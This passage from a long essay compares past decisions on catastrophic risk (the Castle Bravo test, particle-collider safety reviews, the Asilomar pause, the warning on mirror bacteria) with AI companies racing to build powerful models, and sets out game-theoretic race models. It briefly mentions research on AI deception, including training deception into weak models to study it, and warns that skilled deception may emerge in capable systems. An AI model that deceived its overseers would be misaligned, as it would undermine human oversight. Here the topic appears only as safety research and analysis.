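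The physicists deserve credit for pointing out the danger three years before the test and making pessimistic assumptions. But the people who checked the bomb's safety were also building it, and the measurements that could have confirmed their answer came years too late to affect the decision.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT), according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb produced 15 megatons, about a thousand times the yield of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

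The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6 at 40%. The designers expected only lithium-6 to add to the explosion, but lithium-7 turned into tritium, another fusion fuel, much faster than they had thought. The National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the full story of the mistake was still classified.

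In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. This was partly luck, but the two calculations also had different purposes. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the size of an explosion, so an error could make their answer too high or too low. The physicists who studied nitrogen wanted to know whether ignition was possible even on very pessimistic assumptions, so they could make quite large errors and still be right.

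The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere overlooked a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and that by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction had nothing to do with ignition, but the oversight shows that even experts can leave something out when they list the reactions they fear.

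Nobody seems to have warned that the explosion might be so large. The authorities knew about fallout, and the commanders received briefings on weather and radiation. But the US Navy had drawn the 57,000-square-mile "Danger Area" around the site to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, was 14 miles outside it when the bomb went off. Fallout contaminated all 23 crew members, one of whom, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. After the test, the Navy made the area ten times larger.

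*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a US government history, estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation from the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The authorities did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, until two days later. US officials blamed a change in the wind, but according to the National Security Archive, the same history shows that the explosion itself threw the fallout onto nearby islands.

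Major General Percy Clarkson commanded the tests and reported to the Army Chief of Staff, and the physicist Alvin Graves was scientific director. The islanders had no authority over the tests, but on 20 April their representatives petitioned the United Nations for an end to them, or at least for every possible precaution. The United States called their suggestions reasonable but said the tests served "general peace and security". By 14 May it had exploded five more bombs in the same series.

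Governments limited nuclear testing only after the disaster had hurt people. Protests around the world helped start a campaign that led, nine years after the disaster, to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

### The argument for safety may be wrong

Castle Bravo is a favourite example of the philosophers and scientists who study how much to trust reassuring calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really calculating the chance *if the argument is correct*. The full probability also has to include the possibility that the argument contains a mistake:

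P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. That makes the total about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the figure in the report. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

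A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. A mistake can come from any of three places:

- the calculation, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric;
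- the model, as when the designers of Castle Bravo left out the effect of lithium-7;
- the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

A mistake in a forecast of 50% could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but a forecast of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the argument would make even dropping a pencil seem too dangerous, since nobody can be completely certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure is right, the risk in the example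 is still about one in ten million.

The weakest part of the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Most mistakes in a safety report don't make the experiment dangerous, just as most arithmetic mistakes in a proof that a bridge is safe don't make the bridge fall. If that chance were one in a million in the example instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be about two in a billion. So the formula can't establish that the real danger is one in a million, but it does show that nobody should believe a figure of one in a billion just because the calculation looks good.

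For AI, the formula makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk at 10%. It matters much more when a developer claims that the chance of disaster is negligible, because the strength of that claim depends on how likely the developer's tests are to be wrong.

### Could a particle collider destroy the earth?

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, critics worried about three disasters. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the earth. It might make a *strangelet*, a clump of an unusual kind of matter that would convert everything it touched. Or it might make empty space collapse into a more stable state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light, destroying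 everything it reached.

Physicists had already considered some of these possibilities, but much of the pressure for formal safety reviews came from outsiders. The laboratories asked physicists to investigate, and the physicists argued mainly that similar collisions already happen in nature without causing a catastrophe. The Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, many with far more energy than any collider can produce.

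This argument was incomplete, because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon flies off so fast that it might pass through the Moon without doing harm, while two beams that meet head-on could create something slow enough to stay. So physicists looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made in those collisions would gradually slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode more often than astronomers observe. From this, the physicists calculated that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion for each year it ran.

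Ord and colleagues count around thirty steps in that calculation. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument for RHIC. It ignored the familiar problem that only survivors can look back on a record without disasters. They repaired the argument by using the date the earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for life to evolve before a disaster, but the earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

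The best review of the black holes that the LHC might create made several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes that stopped inside the earth, and if these were dangerous, they would have destroyed it long ago. If a black hole was both stable and uncharged, either it would take longer to consume the earth than the earth will last anyway, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

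Three independent arguments are much safer than one. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But these three share some physics and two authors, so a single mistake could affect more than one of them.

Nobody set a maximum acceptable risk for the LHC. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, the chance of destroying the earth, then home to 6.5 billion people, had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had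 justified such a low figure, and wanted more checking before the LHC started.

Ord and colleagues probably demanded too much proof that the LHC was safe. Old stars have survived whichever theory of black holes is right, which makes a catastrophe unlikely even if some of the reasoning is wrong. But they had a good point about who checked the risk, since Mangano worked at CERN, which built the LHC. They suggested that one team should estimate the risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other.

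CERN and the governments that fund it could have stopped the LHC. Opponents asked a court in Hawaii to stop it in 2008, but the judge ruled that she had no jurisdiction. The collider has run since then without any of these disasters. AI developers have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because nature has never produced a superintelligent machine whose effects people could study.

### Biologists pause their own research

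In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They had no good way to calculate whether one of these bacteria might make people ill and spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

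Two years later, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard how well the new methods worked and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy asked Berg to do this. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes they did not naturally have, either for toxins or for antibiotic resistance. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

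In February 1975, about 140 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded.

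The pause worked partly because it was specific. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments they wanted postponed and planned a meeting where scientists would decide what to do next. Researchers could continue their other work and had good reason to expect the pause to end.

No known epidemic came from this research, and the authorities began to relax the rules within a few years. By 1982, diabetics in the United States could use human insulin made by bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been unnecessary. But he was judging in hindsight, and people had become confident partly because of experiments done under the rules. The precautions delayed most researchers by months or a few years.

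The scientists at Asilomar focused on accidents and mostly left weapons aside. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme, which a voluntary agreement among academic researchers could not stop.

### Mirror life

A more recent group of biologists has gone further and asked people not to build *mirror bacteria* at all. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

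Chemists already make mirror-image versions of small proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. Some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror cell. In December 2024, however, 38 scientists published a warning about this in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The immune system recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. If mirror bacteria found enough to eat, they might spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a reliable way to get rid of them.

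The group included people who knew how to do the work, such as Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been trying to make a mirror cell. She signed the warning and gave up the project. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They thought anyone who tried was at least ten years from succeeding.

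Their argument could also be wrong. Mirror bacteria might starve, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong form for them, although the scientists concluded that some kinds could find enough food. But the formula that made the collider reviews less reassuring leaves this warning nearly as alarming. Even a 10% chance that the argument is right would be a good reason not to build something that could kill billions of people. Chemists can still make mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell.

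Since then, scientists have mainly disagreed about where to stop. They met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs easier to produce but would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to building a mirror cell. Anyone who wants to prevent mirror life must therefore choose a stopping point that is early enough to be safe but does not block useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China works on mirror-image enzymes, has argued for continuing research on mirror molecules. The 2024 recommendation has no legal force, and it will be harder to uphold when somebody is close to building a mirror cell.

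### What can these cases show?

The decision to run the Trinity test in 1945 has to be judged on what the people in charge knew then. They had a strong argument that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but no measurements. We now know that it could not have done so, but this does not prove that the decision was sound. A man who fires a gun at a friend because he is almost sure it is empty has behaved badly even if it is empty. By the same standard, the fact that the bacteria turned out to be harmless does not make Berg's pause foolish.

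In my example of a limit of three in a million, everyone on earth, including the physicists, shared the risk of ignition. At Bikini, islanders and fishermen suffered most from other people's mistake. The physicists took more care over the danger that could have killed them too. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but they are a good reason to let the people who would bear the risk, or someone acting for them, check the work.

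Häggström's paper also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said that he would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%. That threshold is more than 6,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström adds that a developer who accepted a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next as well. After 35 releases, humanity's chance of having survived would be about 49% (0.98^35). Repeating a nuclear test of the same size adds little new risk of ignition because the physics is the same each time, but each more capable AI model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not.

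The biologists' restraint is the most encouraging precedent, but they had advantages that AI developers lack. Berg needed the cooperation of a fairly small field in which many people knew one another and depended on public money. Nobody was selling recombinant DNA products in 1974, and nobody sells mirror bacteria now. The physicists of 1945 were less free to stop, because they worked in secret for a government at war. Even so, many of them had joined the project for fear that Germany would build the bomb first, and that original reason for hurrying ended when Germany surrendered, two months before the Trinity test.

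AI companies compete for customers and investors, so a company that pauses alone may lose both to a rival. Berg foresaw this problem in his own field. In a 2008 *Nature* article about Asilomar, he urged publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field.

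## Can careful developers lower the risk by building the technology themselves?

Unlike Berg and his fellow biologists, Anthropic's founders worked in a field that already had powerful companies, and they started another one. They thought people who feared AI could make it safer by building it and influencing their rivals. Amodei calls this the *race to the top*, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals adopt its safer practices to compete.

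In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he was not calling for "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He also admitted that his strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which has more power to make its rivals improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

### The premises

Anthropic published its strategy in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Amodei restated it in his two essays of 2026. Together they give five premises:

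- other people will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part;
- safety researchers need to work on the newest models;
- good practices spread to rivals through hiring, customers and published research;
- a careful company can inform the public and lawmakers about the dangers;
- democracies should not let authoritarian states get ahead.

The first premise is essential, because if nobody else would build powerful AI, a careful company would be creating the danger it wanted to reduce. But the premise isn't enough on its own, since a company that behaved just like its rivals would only add to the race. The other premises describe how a careful company could make a difference.

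How much difference a careful developer can make also depends on how hard AI is to control. If it is easy, Anthropic expected to matter little. If it is hard but possible, the company would find safe methods and spread them. If it is impossible, the company would collect the evidence and warn others. The essay acknowledges that an impossible problem could look like an easy one until AI became very powerful.

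### Would others have built it anyway?

The three best-known companies founded by people who worried about AI are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. In 2021 Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, intending it to put more weight on safety.

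Each group could point to a developer that already existed, so the first premise was stronger each time. But each new company also helped make that premise true. Altman and Musk were reacting to Google, and Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI. DeepMind's founders therefore had to consider the rivals their success might provoke as well as the AI they would build. Each group also relied on its own judgement, which exposed the world to the unilateralist's curse.

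The first premise leaves out when others would build the technology, and a few years could matter a lot. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out *scaling laws*, which describe how AI models improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They then led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. They had a safety reason, which was to study how an AI that could read and write dealt with human values. Google had already invented the type of neural network that GPT-3 used, so someone else would probably have built a similar model within a few years. Even so, Anthropic's future founders probably made the technology they feared arrive sooner.

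Some defenders think it was good that large language models were built early. If they had been built later, computer chips would have been faster, and developers could have jumped straight to much more powerful systems, leaving society less time to get used to weak ones. Critics reply that chipmakers invested heavily because language models had become popular, so delaying the models would have delayed the chips too. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger.

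The evidence that Anthropic itself sped up the race is weaker, at least for its first two years. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and the company merged its two main AI laboratories the following April. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in early 2023. By its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

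A careful developer that builds the technology itself becomes another competitor. A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, was "quite scared" that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI by racing each other, but recognised that large models cost a lot to train and that the companies had to fund this somehow.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

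Anthropic gives several reasons to think they can. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, may appear only in systems nearly as capable as people. Some safety methods work only on large models. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right, and a weak model can't argue well enough. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need access to them to prove it.

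The company adds that buying access to someone else's model isn't enough, because researchers need the model itself to examine its internal workings or change how it learns.

This is a good argument for some kinds of research but not all. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a neural network computes its answers. By 2023, according to the same essay, Anthropic's researchers had used it on small language models to find a mechanism that seemed to explain much of how models learn from examples in a prompt. Anthropic also planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do serious harm.

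Safety researchers may not need their own company either. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like its employees have, so that they could assess its training methods as well as its finished models. If every developer did this, independent researchers could study the newest models without building a competing one. No developer offered anything similar in 2021, when Anthropic started, so safety researchers had a stronger reason to form their own company then than they do now. Such access depends on the companies' permission unless a law requires it.

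Even when researchers need the newest models, they don't need to sell them. Anthropic, for example, studied the first Claude for months before releasing it. Companies sell models to pay for training the next ones, so the need for money explains the race better than the need for research does.

### What have rivals copied?

Amodei's best evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

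Practices could plausibly spread this way, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Hiring can also make other companies less careful, because if the most safety-minded researchers all go to Anthropic, fewer people inside those companies will object to a dangerous decision.

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set stricter precautions for more dangerous models. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR, then part of another organisation, had helped to develop the idea, and the British and South Korean governments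 had pressed companies to sign. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company kept to it.

Outside evaluation may be spreading in the same way. In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each of them to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. Amodei describes this as similar to what Anthropic had promised earlier that month, but the Accord's commitment is weaker. An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy it, and could easily miss what someone with an employee's access would see.

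A practice probably spreads most easily when it is cheap or makes the product better. Customers like models that follow instructions, so methods of training models to do this have spread throughout the industry. Customers have much less reason to care whether a company delays its next model to look for hidden dangers. The designer Andy Matuschak, in his notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay, complained that it didn't explain why other laboratories would take notice of the company's safety work, and that it ignored the enormous incentives for the company's founders, funders and employees to speed up.

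### Information and foreign rivals

A company that builds frontier AI learns about some dangers before anyone else. For instance, it can see how much of its research AI now does. In November 2026, Amodei used Anthropic's position to propose a law with risk assessments, audits and speed limits. Lawmakers may take a warning more seriously from someone who would lose money if they acted on it.

The same position gives people a reason to distrust the warnings. In *The Race to AGI*, the campaign group ControlAI accuses the companies of using fear and self-regulation to keep control of the rules. Some economists and investors also complain that regulation could protect established companies from new competitors. Neither complaint shows that the warnings are false, but an outside evaluator with good access could give the public much of the same information with a weaker conflict of interest.

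Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the strongest version of the premise about authoritarian states. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his view that a country a few months behind might never catch up. If so, each country should race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that this argument overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

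Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument supports having a leading American developer rather than starting another one, since the United States already had OpenAI and Google in 2021. The premise is more useful for deciding how long American companies can wait. The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its best models.

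### When does a new company reduce the risk?

Suppose better practices reduce the total risk from AI by a share r, while the preparation time lost to a faster race raises it by a share a. The new risk is then

new risk = old risk × (1 − r) × (1 + a)

Starting the company helps only if (1 − r)(1 + a) is below 1. If r is 10%, the break-even value of a is about 11%. The company helps when a is 5%, because 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945, and does harm when a is 15%, because 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035.

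Nobody has measured either share, but the formula can be restated in terms of time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a year of ordinary safety research makes all later models 64% less dangerous. At that rate, losing a month of research makes them about 9% more dangerous. A company that cut the risk by 10% would then do more harm than good if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about five weeks. For a company that cut the risk by half, the limit would be eight months.

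Gan's rate is for a period when AI can already write its own software, so it may not apply to 2021. If Amodei is right that safety researchers could learn little from early models, speeding up the field did little harm when Anthropic started and does much more now. The company could have been right to enter the race and still be wrong to keep advancing the frontier at full speed.

The share r refers to the risk from the whole industry, so a company can't estimate it just by comparing itself with its rivals. Suppose two companies are equally dangerous and a third is half as dangerous as either. The total danger falls by a quarter if the third company replaces one of the others, but rises by a quarter if it joins them, even if the race gets no faster. Each of the older companies would then have to become a quarter safer to bring the total back to where it started. This is why the case for Anthropic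 depends heavily on its influence over its rivals, and on whether someone less careful would otherwise have taken its place.

### A race with two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

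A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. When the gain equals the cost, no team can do better by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. This happens when

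s = μ/(e × n)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because the winner then depends more on skill and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Learning more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of a disaster:

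| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team cuts its precautions to keep up when it discovers it is weak, or to stay ahead when it leads and sees a rival close behind. The last two columns show that it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, as long as they aren't too averse to losing.

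More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

All the teams in this model want the same things, so none of them is like Anthropic. But the model can easily include a team that publicly commits to complete safety. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability, and μ and e are both 1. If one team makes the commitment, the other doesn't have to sacrifice as much safety to win. If the second team chooses a safety level s, it loses with probability s²/2, so its expected payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82. At that level, it wins two-thirds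 of the time, and the chance of a disaster is 12%, compared with 50% without the commitment.

However, if the completely safe team joins two teams that are already racing, the chance of a disaster stays at almost exactly 50%. The two older teams still compete with each other, so they settle on a safety level of about 0.48, and one of them wins 96% of the time. If the newcomer races like the others instead, the chance of a disaster rises to 67%. In this example, a careful team lowers the risk far more by replacing a careless team than by joining the race as a third.

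The rewards for skipping safety precautions are probably smaller than in the model. As a commenter in *AI arms race* suggested, AI may need to be safe in some respects to be useful at all, so a company that skipped every precaution might build a product nobody could use.

### Why a company might join a race it wishes nobody were running

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. As more companies join the race, each spends a larger share on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

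Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. For example, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. Success is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster is worth −100 to everyone. A company that was sure to win would expect a loss of 12 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out means an expected loss of 20, so racing is the better choice.

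*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side decides whether to race to build AGI. This is true only if a company's entry doesn't change the risk. If joining the race raised the chance of a disaster from 20% to 30%, the winner would expect to lose 23, and the company should stay out. So even a purely selfish company needs to know how much it would speed up its rivals.

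The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offers some support for the idea that a careful company can lower the risk. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. The model also suggests that a company investing billions in the race might sincerely ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

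In this model, more money always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, they also spend some of it on safety and the risk of catastrophe falls, but when there are many, the risk rises. The companies that might use extra resources well are therefore the ones with the fewest competitors.

### How much can one company's restraint achieve?

Gan puts numbers on the race. In his model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to finish first for three reasons:

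- money earned sooner is worth more;
- a laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates;
- the first to finish has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

A laboratory will wait another month only if waiting reduces the danger enough to offset what the laboratory loses. In Gan's main scenario, the necessary reduction is 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger from each month. Impatience for the money accounts for 0.25 points, disregard for the danger to others for 0.5, and competition for the prize for 7.5. If the three laboratories decided together, they would wait another month for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because one of them would win the prize whatever speed they chose.

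When the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 6%. If the chance at full speed were 25% instead, the common rule would cut it to about 4%.

When only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two also slow a little, reducing the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is a large improvement, but only about a quarter of the reduction expected if all three laboratories slowed to that pace.

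The risk also depends on the number of laboratories. Two racing laboratories take almost 28 months and run a 53% risk. If the danger at any given speed stays the same, adding a third shortens the race to 18 months and raises the risk to 75%, a relative increase of about 42%. In the entry formula, a third company would therefore have to cut the total risk by at least 29% to make up for its entry, and few companies could be confident of doing that. But if someone else would have become the third competitor anyway, a careful founder wouldn't cause the increase.

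Gan doesn't show that AI companies behave like this. He assumes that laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain that share. The 75% figure is again the AI Futures Project's judgment. His common rule also cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a pause.

Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This result is awkward for Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it generally kept such research private to avoid speeding up the field. Keeping it private is probably the better policy for a company acting alone. If it published, its rivals would gain from its findings without having to share their own, and so would foreign developers, which Gan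 leaves out.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful about companies restraining themselves. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any time, and safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. The further it goes past that limit, the higher the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

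If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing forever is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A careful company has its best opportunity in this middle range, where slowing down visibly may persuade its rival that both can be careful without losing out. Amodei's September essay may have helped in this way, since Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon backed the idea of pacing.

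However, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so learning about a close rival only tempts them to cut corners. Real AI companies make decisions every month and can respond, so evaluators who let each company check on the others are more likely to help than to harm. They could still do harm by revealing that two companies were nearly level if neither trusted the other.

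### When only careful companies use safety research

Some supporters of regulation argue that better safety research could put the company least likely to use it in the lead. Safety tests take time and computing power, and a model that fails one may need months of further work. If no law requires the tests, only careful companies will adopt them, and those companies will fall behind. The gap then grows because investors and customers move to the leader, which also has the best AI to help with its own research.

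Even a small delay can be enough for a careful developer to lose its lead. If a new model takes four months to build and extra tests add 10% to that time, then after ten models a company that runs the tests will be four months behind one that doesn't. The leading American companies are rarely more than four months apart.

Anthropic's own history is some evidence against this argument. It started years after OpenAI and DeepMind, described itself as the careful one, and still became one of the leading companies. Its reputation may have helped it attract researchers and customers. Critics can reply that it kept up because it was not much more careful than the others, and that its success can't show what would happen to a company that accepted long delays.

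Safety research can also make racing less attractive for everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes firms more willing to pace themselves, though it never rules out a race completely. This only partly answers the objection about companies that could use the research but choose not to, because both firms in the model benefit from the same safety knowledge.

Even when every company uses better safety research, they may respond by developing the technology faster, which offsets some of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to the same plan, but they race harder, so it falls only to 66%. Across the range of improvements he tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit, so the research is still well worth doing.

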